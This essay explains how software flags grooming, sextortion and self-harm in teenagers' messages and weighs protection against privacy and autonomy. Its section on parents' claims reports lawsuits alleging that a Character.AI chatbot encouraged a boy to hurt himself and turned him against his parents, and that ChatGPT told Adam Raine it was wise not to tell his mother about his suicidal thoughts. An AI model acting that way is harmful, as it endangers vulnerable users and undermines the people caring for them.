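# Automated detection of risky messages to and from teenagers: protection, privacy and autonomy

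## What does automated risk detection do, and who sees the result?

Automated risk detection uses software to sort messages, images or whole conversations into risky and not risky. For teenagers (people aged 13 to 17), it mostly looks for grooming, sexual extortion, bullying, and signs of self-harm or suicide. In grooming, an adult wins a young person's trust in order to exploit them sexually. In sexual extortion, someone threatens to spread intimate pictures unless the victim pays or sends more. Parents subscribe to detection software, school districts run it on students' accounts, and phone makers, game companies and messaging services build it into their products. Chatbot companies have added it more recently, since some teenagers turn to a chatbot when they are in crisis.

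Roblox (2025), whose gaming platform is popular with children, reports an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. That is too many for people to read, so software reads them first, and people see only what it picks out, if they see anything. A flag is the software's mark that something may be risky, and an alert is a notice sent to a person because of a flag. The recipient is whoever sees either one, who may be the teenager, a parent, a school, company staff or the police. A flag doesn't protect anyone by itself, so much depends on who receives it and what they do next.

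### From message to action

The software first needs access to the content, which it can get from the phone, from an account that a school or parent controls, or from the servers of the company that carries the messages. It then classifies this content. The crudest method is to check for forbidden words, which works badly for grooming because grooming often begins with friendly and supportive talk.

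Roblox has published a fairly full account of Sentinel, a system that uses a subtler method. Sentinel collects text chat in one-minute snapshots and turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares each embedding with two collections. One comes from the chats of users with long, clean records, and the other contains only about 13,000 examples from conversations in which human moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A message closer to the harmful collection gets a higher risk score, and a message that resembles neither collection drops out. In Roblox's illustration, "Hey,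 how are you?" falls on the harmless side and "Where are you from?" on the harmful side. Children often ask each other where they are from, so one such message is not enough for a flag.

Sentinel therefore looks for a pattern by measuring skewness, the degree to which a few extreme values stretch a set of numbers to one side. An average can hide those values. Suppose a man sends 97 messages scoring 0.1 and three scoring 0.9 (invented figures). His average is 0.124, about the same as that of a chatty child whose messages all score slightly above 0.1. But his scores have a skewness of about 5.5, while scores spread evenly around their average have a skewness of zero. Sentinel flags a user when their pattern leans far enough towards the harmful examples.

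Someone has to set the threshold at which detection software flags a message. A low threshold produces more false alarms, which are flags on harmless content, and a high one produces more misses, which are harmful messages that go unflagged. Better software can reduce both, but any given program still requires this choice. The choice is as much moral as technical, because false alarms frighten families for no reason and misses leave teenagers at risk without anyone noticing. Some companies openly prefer false alarms to misses. Under the policy in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), Meta alerts parents even when a teenager's intent in a chat with its chatbot, Meta AI, is ambiguous, and it accepts that some alerts will have no real cause.

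A trained person may review a flagged message before an alert goes out. Meta's staff review every flagged chat first, though the company links this to the period in which it is still improving its detection. Roblox employs analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents. Gaggle, an American firm that monitors students' accounts for schools, uses two rounds of review. According to its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, one reviewer removes false alarms and a second judges how serious and urgent the remaining items are. Gaggle says about 0.0036% of items turn out to be incidents that an adult needs to know about. It has also put its volume at about 10 billion items in a school year, which would imply some 360,000 incidents. Human review spares people false alarms but reduces privacy, because a stranger reads the flagged messages, including those where nothing is wrong.

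Last comes the action, which can be anything from a safety tip on the teenager's screen to a police officer at the door.

### Where the software can sit

A parent's monitoring app is installed on the teenager's devices and connects to their accounts. Bark's *#1 Parental Text Message Monitor App* advertises a $19-a-month service that scans texts, email, saved photos and videos, and more than 30 apps and platforms, and alerts the parent to signs of bullying, predators or suicidal thoughts. The content it can scan varies by device, partly because Apple limits what such apps can manage on an iPhone. These apps also scan what the teenager's friends write to them, and the friends' parents may never have heard of the app.

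A messaging service can run detection on its own servers, as Roblox does, if it can read the messages. End-to-end encryption prevents the service from reading them by scrambling each message so that only the devices in the conversation hold the key to unscramble it. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, names Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage among the services that use end-to-end encryption.

Instagram used to offer encrypted chats as an option but withdrew them on 8 May 2026 (CADE Project, *Instagram ended support for encrypted chats in May 2026*). Shortly before the change, Gioino (2026), in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*, wrote that it would let Instagram read users' direct messages again. Even when chats are encrypted, some information remains visible. In *Our Approach to Safer Private Messaging* (2021), Meta planned to look for suspicious accounts by their behaviour in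 the unencrypted parts of its platforms. *It Takes a Village* (Sweigart, Park and Wisniewski, 2025), an overview of work on young people's online safety, points to metadata, which is information about a conversation other than its content, such as how long it lasts.

On-device detection runs on the phone itself. It can check an outgoing message before the phone encrypts it, or an incoming one after the phone decrypts it, so the content need not leave the device to be checked. Apple's Communication Safety, which is on by default for users under 18, works this way. If a photo or video appears to show nudity or gore, the phone blurs it, warns the user and offers ways to leave the conversation, block the contact or message a trusted adult. Apple does not receive the photo or video, or any notice that the phone detected it. Instagram has a similar tool for nude images in direct messages. Meta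 explained in *New Tools to Help Protect Against Sextortion and Intimate Image Abuse* (2024) that the tool would work even in encrypted chats, and that Meta would not have access to the images unless someone reported them.

A scan that runs on the phone can still send its result elsewhere. The Internet Society's *Fact Sheet* (2020) describes designs in which the phone checks a message before sending it and then notifies a third party, such as the police, often without the user's knowledge. The Society, which campaigns for strong encryption, regards this as a breach of the confidentiality that encryption promises. Apple's feature and a police reporting tool could use the same scanning technique on the phone but differ in who receives the result.

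School monitoring is tied to a student's school account. Gaggle covers email, documents, chat and calendar entries that students produce with school-provided tools, and tells families that it does not monitor personal devices. However, the school district of Austin, Texas, explains in *Gaggle Student Safety Device Monitoring* that monitoring continues whenever a student logs into the school account, including on the student's own laptop or phone.

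A company that runs a chatbot has access to the conversation from the start, because its own system is the other participant. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the arrangement for ChatGPT. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the system looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm. A small trained team reviews what the system finds, and if there are signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. Meta has a similar arrangement for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools.

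### One flag, five recipients

An invented case illustrates the differences. Dana is 15. In an online game she meets a player who calls himself Kit and says he is 17, although he talks about his job and his car. They chat for three weeks, mostly about the game, and Kit is kind to her when she has a bad day at school. Then he asks whether her parents ever look at her phone. Next he asks for a picture of her face, and then for one she wouldn't show anyone else. Dana has not answered when software flags the conversation.

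If the flag goes to Dana, she sees a warning that the conversation resembles grooming. She can block Kit, ask a friend, tell an adult or carry on, and nobody else finds out unless she tells them.

If a teenage girl's father sees the result, he can help her end the contact, or he can take away her phone and make her wish he hadn't found out.

If the result goes to a teenager's school, a counsellor may call her out of class to talk, and staff who see her every day will know something about her private life that she did not choose to tell them.

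If the result goes to company staff, they can look at Kit's other conversations, close his account and report him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects such reports. But Dana may never learn why he disappeared.

If the police receive the result, they can try to find out who Kit really is and whether he has approached other children, but Dana may have to answer their questions and hand over her phone as evidence.

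Whether anything is flagged depends on where the software runs and what it checks. Apple's feature checks pictures and video, so it wouldn't respond when Kit asked for a nude photo, but it would intervene when Dana was about to send one. Gaggle would detect the exchange only if they wrote to each other through Dana's school account. Bark would need access to the app they used.

### What separates help from surveillance

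Monitoring is any regular checking of a teenager's communications, open or secret, by a person or by software. Surveillance is monitoring that the teenager cannot refuse and whose results go to someone with power over them. *The Monitored Generation*, an essay from the youth media organisation VoiceBox, uses the word "surveillance" more loosely but makes a similar distinction, based on consent, between collaborative oversight and controlling surveillance. Consent is very important, but it is only one of several things to consider.

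Monitoring tools differ in whether they tell the teenager about the monitoring. Under the *Parental controls* standard in a code from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, a service that lets parents monitor a child should show the child an obvious sign, such as a lit icon, whenever monitoring is active. When Meta (2026) extended its alerts about repeated searches for suicide and self-harm terms to the EU, Brazil and India, it told both teenagers and supervising parents in advance. A hidden app on Dana's phone could send her father the same alert, but she would learn about the app and the alert at the same time.

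Knowing about monitoring is of limited use to teenagers who cannot refuse it. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child, in its 2021 general comment on the digital environment, holds that digital surveillance of children should not take place without a right to object, in schools as well as in commercial settings. Austin's schools have no process for opting out. OpenAI's design gives teenagers some choice, since they must accept the link and can later undo it, but undoing it sends the parent a notice. A parent who pays for the phone can also make acceptance a condition of having one. Apple's feature leaves the choice largely to teenagers, who can open a blurred picture after the warnings, although a child under 13 may need a parent's passcode.

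It also matters how much of the message the alert includes. Dana's father could learn only that she may be in contact with someone dangerous, or he could read three weeks of chat, including messages about bad days at school. Bark alerts parents to possible problems and withholds the rest. Meta gives parents the general topics of a teenager's chatbot conversations (*Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). When Gaggle finds a sexual image of a child, it tells the school that the image exists but does not send the image.

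Some flags are wrong. Austin's schools acknowledge that alerts sometimes concern class assignments, and leave it to administrators and counsellors to work out which ones. The UN Committee wants children as well as parents to be able to correct inaccurate data, while Gaggle promises to support correction by parents. Sweigart and colleagues describe a dashboard that lets teenagers give feedback on the software's judgements, which the software then learns from. If Kit were really Dana's cousin asking for a holiday photo, Dana could clear it up fastest, but only if somebody asked her.

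Whether an alert brings support or punishment may depend on the school district. The same message may lead to a talk with a counsellor in one district and a visit from a police officer in another. Gaggle says its service is not meant to get students into trouble, and it describes calling local police as a last resort, when a child's life appears to be in imminent danger and three attempts to reach the school's contacts have failed. In Austin, which also uses Gaggle, alerts about a possible imminent risk go immediately, at any time, to the school district police's dispatch desk, which contacts an officer to respond.

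All of this bears on autonomy, the ability and standing to run one's own life by one's own judgement. Autonomy grows through adolescence, and Dana, at 15, has it in part. Does software that reads her messages leave her better able to run her own life, or does it give other people more control over it? How does the answer change with who sees the flag and what they do about it?

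## Why let software read a teenager's messages?

Supporters of risk detection make four main arguments. Serious harm happens in private messages, and many victims never tell an adult. Teenagers make worse decisions under pressure than when they are calm. Parents have a duty to protect their children and need information to do it. Finally, software that passes on only the dangerous part of a conversation intrudes less than a parent who reads all of it.

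### Harm in private

Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. One in five of the teenagers said they had experienced sexual extortion, whether the picture was real or fake. In the whole sample, including the 18- to 20-year-olds looking back, 285 people had experienced it as minors. Of these, 81% received the threats only through technology, mostly social media and messaging services, and 15% said they had physically hurt themselves in response.

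Money is a growing motive. An offender with a fake account persuades a boy to send a nude picture, then immediately demands payment. NCMEC (2026), the American centre that would receive a company's report about Kit, counted more than 50,000 reports of this kind in 2025, up from about 36,000 the year before. By August 2026 it had received over 40,000 more, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion*. The centre knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who have killed themselves after such blackmail, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

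Grooming and bullying are widespread too, though estimates depend heavily on the question asked. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that about one in seven children aged 10 to 15 had experienced grooming-type behaviour online, from an adult or from a child at least four years older. ASIS International's *Fast Facts* cites American research from 2025 in which 58% of 13- to 17-year-olds had experienced cyberbullying. *Nearly Nine In 10 US Teenagers Have Been Cyberbullied, Study Finds* reports a much higher figure from another American study, probably mainly because the two studies defined cyberbullying differently. The second study also produced a narrower, more useful figure, with 38% of nearly 2,700 school students reporting direct threats by text or direct message.

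Much of this happens where no adult would see it. In a 2021 Meta survey, 19% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported seeing nude or sexual images they did not want to see. The Star's *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that users sent most sexually explicit images by private message, and that Meta has to consider privacy when it reviews them. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) notes that he called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". His criticism is fair, although Meta is better placed than anyone to produce a better measure.

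The case for software is much stronger because victims often don't ask for help. UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) surveyed about 21,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in 21 countries, not including the United States or Britain. About one in five had experienced sexual exploitation or abuse through digital technology within a year. Victims told nobody in 41% of cases, and they went to the police, a social worker or a helpline in fewer than 1%. Those who did talk most often told a friend, so the share of cases that reached no adult is probably well above 41%. Only 16% of the American victims of sexual extortion in Thorn's research had told no one, but just 23% had told a parent or another trusted relative.

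These figures may overstate how common sexual extortion is. Thorn builds child-protection technology, as it says in *New data reveals the devastating toll of sextortion on kids* (2025), so it has an interest in the problem looking large. Its 2023 survey of children aged 9 to 17 put sexual extortion at 6%. Thorn attributes the rise since then partly to margin of error, partly to moving the question from the end of the survey to near the start, and partly to real growth. UNICEF's one in five covers harms ranging from unwanted exposure to sexual content, which accounts for most of the figure, to blackmail. NCMEC counts reports rather than children, and a 2024 law that requires American companies to report online enticement has raised its totals. But even 6% would mean one or two victims in an ordinary school class, which is enough to make the harm worth preventing.

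A more serious difficulty is that the offender is often someone the child knows rather than a stranger like Kit. This was true in 57% of UNICEF's cases. In Australia, eSafety's *1 in 4 girls sexually propositioned online before adulthood* found that nearly half of those who shared a young person's sexual images without consent were romantic partners under 18. Software that looks for predatory adults will miss many of these cases, and catching them will often mean reporting one teenager for what he did to another.

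Some victims stay silent because of how they expect adults to react. A young woman in the Dominican Republic told UNICEF's interviewers that she hid the abuse from her parents because she expected them to cut off her internet access. A software alert to her parents would have brought about what she feared. Other reasons for silence were more common. Of the survey's victims who had told no one, 25% said they did not know where to go or whom to tell, 18% said they were embarrassed or ashamed, and only 7% said they were worried about getting into trouble. An alert could help those who don't know where to turn if it led them to someone who can help, but an alert alone doesn't guarantee that.

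### Judgement under pressure

Adults are also exploited online, but few people think this justifies software that reports their messages to relatives. Treating teenagers differently is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Justifying it requires showing that something about teenagers' choices makes interference more acceptable than it would be for adults.

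The usual answer comes from developmental psychology. Psychologists distinguish "cold" judgement, made calmly and with time to think, from "hot" judgement, made in a state of emotion or in front of friends. Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg (2005) tested the difference in *Peer Influence on Risk Taking, Risk Preference, and Risky Decision Making in Adolescence and Adulthood*. They had 306 people play a driving game in which a traffic light turned yellow and a crash could follow at any moment. Players earned more by driving further but lost their gains if they crashed. Some played alone, and others played while two people their own age watched. An audience roughly doubled the risks that 13- to 16-year-olds took, raised them by about half among 18- to 22-year-olds, and made no difference to older adults.

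In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Grace Icenogle and colleagues measured cognitive capacity and psychosocial maturity in more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Reasoning and memory reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint, resistance to peer influence and the tendency to think ahead did not until after 18. So a 16-year-old who understands in a classroom why nobody should send a nude picture to a stranger may still send one.

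Sexual extortion seems well suited to exploiting this gap. In a small group of 56 victims in Thorn's data who had knowingly shared the picture with someone they knew only online, 29% faced demands within a day. Across all victims, 18% responded to the threats by sending more sexual pictures or videos of themselves, which gave the blackmailer more to threaten them with. People make this bad decision when they are terrified and alone.

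The psychological evidence is easy to overstate. A driving game in a laboratory is very different from three weeks of flattery in a private chat. The findings are also averages, and many 15-year-olds are steadier than many 30-year-olds. The weakness continues past 18, too. Alexandra Cohen and colleagues found in *When Is an Adolescent an Adult?* (2016) that under negative emotion, people aged 18 to 21 were worse than those over 21 at holding back a response. If hot judgement alone justified monitoring a 17-year-old, it would be hard to explain why a university shouldn't monitor its first-year students.

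A simpler argument also applies to many of these cases. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Dana is in a similar position. She thinks she is talking to a boy of 17, and if Kit is a grown man, she has not chosen to send pictures to a grown man. Even with excellent judgement, she would still be in danger. But when there is only a risk of harm, and time to speak, Mill held that one should warn the person and let him choose. He made exceptions for children and for people too excited to reflect, and a frightened 15-year-old roughly fits both.

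If the trouble is bad decisions in a few heated moments, the natural remedy is to interrupt those moments with information and time to think. That doesn't require anyone to read what a teenager writes when calm. The argument also assumes that whoever receives the alert is calmer than the teenager, but a father who has just read "possible predator" on his phone may not be.

### What parents are owed

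Many parents would consider the psychology irrelevant. Because they are responsible for their children, they think they are entitled to know when a child is in danger. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, a July 2026 proposal from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank, applies this view to chatbots.

The best evidence for letting software read a teenager's messages comes from lawsuits. According to one, the parents of J.F., an autistic boy in Texas, had banned social media at home and blocked every app rated above 12+. The App Store rated the chatbot service Character.AI 12+, so he could download it at 15. When he stopped talking and lost weight, his parents searched his phone, found nothing, restricted his screen time further and asked his therapist for help. They discovered only months later that a chatbot had been encouraging him to hurt himself and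 turning him against them.

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025. OpenAI's moderation system had flagged over 300 of his messages to ChatGPT as self-harm content, with the rate rising from about two a week in December to 20 a week by April. According to the family's complaint, nobody notified his parents. When he considered telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts, the chatbot told him it was wise not to. The Institute concludes that parents in such cases "were denied information and authority that should have been theirs."

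This argument for warning someone about a boy in that much danger is very hard to rebut. A company had hundreds of indications that a child might die, and privacy can't justify leaving the people who loved him with none.

Beyond a warning, the Institute wants American legislators to require companies to link every minor's account, by default, to a custodial account held by a parent. Parents would choose between weekly summaries, real-time alerts and closer monitoring, and could set limits in plain words, such as keeping every conversation at the level of a PG-13 film. They would also receive alerts when the system detected certain words, including "suicide", "anxiety", "depressed" and "sex". The parent of a 17-year-old would have the same final say as the parent of an 8-year-old. The proposal contains no exception for teenagers whose parents are a danger to them.

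A duty to protect a child gives a parent a claim only to the information that protection requires. The inference from duty to authority overlooks this limit. Similarly, a doctor's duty to a patient does not entitle the doctor to read the patient's letters. Adam Raine's parents needed to know that he was suicidal, but they could have known that without a system that reports every teenager who asks a chatbot about exam anxiety.

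In *Family Values* (2014), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift offer a theory of why the claim is limited. They argue that children do not belong to their parents and have interests of their own. But young children cannot look after those interests, and they do best in a close, loving relationship with a few particular adults who have the authority to make decisions for them. Adults benefit too, because raising a child is a kind of intimacy that friendship and marriage cannot replace. Parents therefore have real rights, but only those that such a relationship requires, and the child's interests, including an interest in becoming autonomous, limit those rights.

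When applied to messages, this reasoning supports Dana's father wanting to know about Kit, but it gives him no obvious right to know what Dana told her friends about him. Any right he has to look should shrink as she approaches 18. Even where he is entitled to look, he has reason not to, because his authority exists partly for the sake of a relationship in which she tells him things.

The Institute's reasonable reply is that somebody must decide where the limit lies, and that parents know their own children better than a technology company or Congress does. Families differ, and a rule that suits one 14-year-old may be absurd for another. Brighouse and Swift would also leave parents considerable discretion. But discretion over how to protect a child is different from a final say over everything she reads and writes.

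Extending the proposal from chatbots to ordinary messages raises a further problem. A chatbot conversation involves only one child, but when Dana writes to a friend, the conversation also includes the friend's words, and Dana's father has no parental authority over the friend.

### A filter instead of a reader

Detection software seems to offer a way to reconcile privacy with protection, because it can alert parents while withholding almost all of a teenager's messages from them. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, makes this case in *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026). He believes that teenagers have a right to privacy and that parents need to know if a child may be at risk of self-harm. He supports Meta's alerts about chatbot conversations because they warn parents without showing them the transcript.

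If a parent would otherwise read all of a teenager's messages, software that scans them leaves the teenager with far more privacy. A mother who searches her son's phone for signs of bullying will also read his jokes about her and what he thinks of a girl in his class. Software can scan the same messages and report only threats. By Gaggle's account, only a tiny share of what it scans needs an adult's attention.

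But most parents would not otherwise read all of their teenagers' messages. They don't have time, and the teenager would notice that the phone was missing. These obstacles have protected teenagers' privacy without anybody having to defend it. Software removes them, since it can read every message for years, for a small subscription or as a default setting. The argument works for teenagers whose parents would have read everything, because detection gives them more privacy. But there are surely many more teenagers whose parents would have read nothing, and the argument fails for them because detection reduces their privacy.

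The filter also protects privacy less than it seems to, because the dangerous part of a conversation is often the most private part. A program that searches for self-harm, sexual contact and despair will pick out the messages a teenager would least like an adult to see. A father who receives one alert may read only a few words, but he may learn from them that his son is gay or that his daughter has had sex. A word list of the kind the America First Policy Institute proposes would routinely reveal such information.

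Despite these objections, software intrudes less than a human reader if it replaces one, looks only for a narrow range of serious dangers, and reports no more than the recipient needs in order to act. When detection runs on the phone and alerts only the phone's owner, the objections largely don't apply, because no other person learns anything. When it runs constantly and reports anything that might be a concern to a parent, comparing it with a parent reading everything mostly serves to make it sound mild.

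### Safety first, for those under 18

Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that his company's principles of safety, freedom and privacy conflict, and he defends ranking them differently for teenagers and adults. He puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, but gives privacy and freedom high priority for adults. He thinks conversations with AI deserve protection like that of conversations with a doctor or a lawyer, with exceptions for the gravest risks, and that adults should be able to use ChatGPT largely as they like.

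His stated reason is that the technology is new and powerful, and that minors need significant protection. The company therefore estimates each user's age from behaviour and, when in doubt, treats the user as a minor. ChatGPT is to refuse to discuss suicide with teenagers, even in a creative writing exercise, although it may help an adult write a story involving suicide. If the company cannot reach the parents of a suicidal teenager and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities.

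Altman deserves credit for stating a ranking, since most companies say only that they have "balanced" these values. OpenAI contacts parents about signs of acute distress but does not send them every transcript, which suggests that it gives safety more weight for teenagers without giving it all the weight. If safety strictly came "ahead of" privacy, any gain in safety, however small, would outweigh any loss of privacy, however large. That would justify sending parents every transcript, because now and then one would reveal something the alerts had missed. OpenAI's apparent view is much more defensible, but it doesn't settle the actual disagreement, which is over how serious a danger must be before it outweighs a teenager's privacy.

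The ranking also changes overnight on a user's 18th birthday, although their psychology does not. This objection is not decisive, because a law or company policy has to draw a line somewhere, but it is a reason to doubt that a user aged 17 years and 11 months has almost none of the claim to confidentiality that Altman defends for adults.

In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025), a former head of youth policy at Meta, objects to the idea that privacy must shrink for safety to grow, or the reverse. She praises Altman's candour and accepts that the tension is partly real, since guessing ages from behaviour comes close to surveillance, while collecting less data may let younger teenagers go undetected. But she thinks that talk of a trade-off makes companies overlook designs that serve both values, such as estimating age on the device itself. Her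 point also applies to alerts, because a teenager who expects a chatbot to report her may stop telling it anything, and the alerts would then reduce her privacy without making her safer.

Even so, these arguments give good reason to warn somebody sometimes. Some teenagers are in serious danger, software can sometimes detect it when no person can, and choosing to warn nobody in those cases leaves some of them to be harmed. But this doesn't yet show that the person warned should be a parent. The figures on harm support warning whoever can stop it, who may be a company's staff or the police. The evidence on judgement supports giving the teenager herself a moment to think. The duty of parents is a reason to tell them, but only what they need to know.

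## What does being monitored take from a teenager?

A father who monitors his daughter's messages may learn more than he needs to know and never act on it or mention it. Critics of monitoring think she has still lost something, but they disagree about whether it is privacy, some of her future freedom, her parents' trust, or ease in talking to her friends. Each claim needs its own argument, and some arguments are much better than others.

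### Two ideas of privacy

Many writers understand privacy as control over information about oneself. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American legal scholar Alan Westin defined it as people's claim to decide when, how and how far others learn about them. Dana told Kit, but not her father, about her bad days at school. On this view, she loses privacy if an app sends her father the chat, even if he is kind about what he reads.

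Defining privacy as control has an awkward consequence for software. Suppose a program reads everything Dana writes for three years and never flags any of it. No person has learned anything about her, but she never controlled whether someone would, because the program could have flagged any message on any day. She has therefore lost privacy if privacy means control, but not if it depends on what other people actually know. A lodger whose landlord keeps a key for emergencies is in a different position from a lodger with the only key, and Dana seems to differ from an unmonitored teenager in the same way, even if it seems odd to call a program an invasion of privacy when nobody sees its results.

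The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a different account of privacy, which she calls contextual integrity, in *Privacy in Context* (2009). People have privacy when information about them moves according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. These norms cover who may pass on what, to whom and on what terms. A patient who describes a rash to a doctor expects the doctor to consult a colleague if necessary, but not to ring the patient's employer. In *Leave them kids alone?*, Bagattini (2025) applies the theory to children online. For a young child, he writes, privacy mainly means keeping basic personal details from strangers, while for an adolescent it increasingly involves friendships, identity and how she presents herself to others.

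Under Nissenbaum's theory, we can judge Dana's conversations separately. When she complains to a friend about her father, she relies on the norms of friendship, and sending him a copy plainly breaks them. If Kit lied to her about his age, he has already broken the norms she relied on, and warning someone who can stop him doesn't break them again. But her father can deal with Kit without reading about her bad days at school, so those messages should stay private.

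But norms change. Shmueli and Blecher-Prigat observe in *Privacy for Children* that society once encouraged good parents to trust their children and now encourages them to protect their children, even by invading their privacy. Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families, writes alongside VoiceBox's essay that parents who don't use the available tools may come to look neglectful. If every family in Dana's street read its teenagers' messages, reading them might no longer breach a norm. Nissenbaum responds to this problem by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting. Friends need to confide in each other, so a practice that stops them is bad for friendship however common it becomes. That is a good answer, but it shifts the question from existing norms to what teenagers need in order to have friends and grow up.

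### The future she might have had

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg made the best-known argument for keeping children's future options open. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), he distinguished rights that adults and children share, such as the right not to be assaulted, from rights that only an autonomous adult can exercise, such as freedom of religion. He thought children hold these adult rights "in trust", meaning that they cannot exercise them yet but other people can already violate them. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby who cannot yet walk down a street. Anyone who cut off the baby's legs would already have violated the baby's right to walk there later.

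Feinberg's argument extends to phones. An adult has the right to decide who knows about her sexuality, her health and her past. An alert that tells a father his 15-year-old daughter is attracted to girls takes that decision away before she is an adult, and it can't be undone, because nobody can make him forget. For information like this, the comparison with the baby's legs is less far-fetched than it sounds. But most of what teenagers write to each other is gossip, homework and weekend plans, and a parent who reads it doesn't take away a choice they would have as adults.

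Millum thinks the argument fails even on its own terms. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If a man agrees today to lend his pen, it makes no difference that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. So the fact that a child will be autonomous later doesn't show, without further argument, that nobody may make a choice for her today. Feinberg sometimes wrote as if children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible, but Millum shows that this would make much ordinary parenting wrong. He imagines a mother who takes an attractive job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons. She has made it harder for him to become a musician, but hardly anyone would say she has violated his rights.

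A right to a reasonable range of options, which sounds more sensible, requires a way to decide which options matter, and Feinberg's argument doesn't provide one. In *No right to an open future* (2025), Millum concludes that the phrase obscures the considerations that matter, and that the valid claims people make with it rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. This seems correct for messages. How badly an alert harms Dana depends on what it reveals and to whom, and calling the harm a closed future adds little.

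The open-future argument can also support monitoring. Suicide closes off every option a teenager has, and a blackmailer who spreads a picture of her may close off several. Bandman explains in *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) that Feinberg compared the adult who guards a child's rights to a trustee, who protects them partly against the child herself. A trustee who knew that a 15-year-old was about to send a nude picture to a blackmailer would surely step in. Someone who cares about open futures should therefore want adults to intervene when a teenager is in grave danger, but object to alerts that reveal a teenager's sexuality for no good reason.

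### A claim she has now

A better argument starts from the autonomy that teenagers already have. Even Millum accepts that a child's "nascent autonomy deserves some respect" when she can partly think for herself, and that this may mean letting her make some decisions. Dana already chooses her friends and decides what to tell them.

In 2013, Kay Mathiesen argued that parents should not follow the advice of official guides and parenting websites to check which sites their children visited and which messages they sent and received. She reasoned, roughly, that children can already manage some of their own exchanges with other people, and that respecting this ability means leaving those exchanges alone. She also argued that children need privacy to develop the ability further and to learn how to form close relationships. She concluded that they have a right to privacy from their parents, and that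 routine monitoring violates it.

Bagattini calls this a *pro tanto* right, meaning that it always counts but something weightier can override it. Mathiesen can therefore accept that a parent may look at a child's messages when the child is in serious danger, but she rules out checking them routinely, just in case. She also doubts that the law should enforce the right inside families, where she thinks enforcement would do more harm than good.

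The link between privacy and relationships is the best part of her case. James Rachels argued in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975) that people maintain different kinds of relationship partly by deciding who may know what about them. Part of having a best friend, for example, is telling her things you wouldn't tell your dentist. A teenager learns to make these distinctions through practice, and she can't practise properly if a parent has access to everything.

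Even if teenagers need some privacy to develop, they may not need all their messages to be private. Dana can also talk to her friends in the park. Millum notes that people may need to practise a capacity to develop it, as nobody learns to speak without speaking, but he thinks they probably need few opportunities to do so. Mathiesen's case is therefore strong against a parent who reads everything but weaker against software that reports only grave dangers. Against such software, she has to rely more on the claim that a teenager's present abilities deserve respect, whether or not privacy improves them.

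### The chance to be trusted

Rooney (2010), in *Trusting children*, thinks monitoring deprives children of trust, which she treats as distinct from privacy. She distinguishes two ways adults trust children. Sometimes an adult relies on a child, for instance to keep a secret. At other times an adult trusts a child for the child's own benefit, for instance by saying "I trust you to climb that tree safely." The adult is not sure the child can do it, but expresses confidence to help the child become someone who can.

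Trust of this kind involves risk, because the child must be able to let the adult down. Rooney gives the example of a child who stays away from a swimming pool because a camera would set off an alarm. Neither the child nor the parents find out whether the child would have behaved responsibly without the alarm. Rooney concludes that children who are watched all the time lose opportunities to become competent and to show that they are trustworthy. They also learn less about whom to trust, because they infer from the equipment that someone around them is dangerous but can't tell who.

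She adds that technology leaves less room for negotiation. A 14-year-old can argue for a later curfew, keep to it for a month and then ask for another half hour. A classroom camera works the same way for every pupil, however much trust each has earned. A monitoring app can have different settings for each child, but somebody has to remember to change them, and a parent who feels safer with the app on has little reason to change them.

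The argument is weakest for the most serious dangers. One of Rooney's examples is a school canteen that replaces cash with a card so that parents can see what their children buy. A child who wastes her lunch money learns something and loses only a lunch, but nobody should have to learn about sexual extortion by experiencing it. Rooney accepts in principle that some dangers call for protection, since she would hold a two-year-old's hand beside a busy street, but she says little about how to tell which risks children can learn from and which only harm them. It matters whether the teenager can recover from the mistake and whether she can see the danger at all. Dana can learn to handle a rude stranger, but she can't learn much from Kit until she knows he is lying, and by then he may have the picture.

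Software that reports only serious danger also leaves most of the trust intact. Dana's father could still trust her with her friendships, her money and her Saturday nights while a program scanned her messages for grooming. Rooney's objection applies much more strongly to a parent who wants to know everything.

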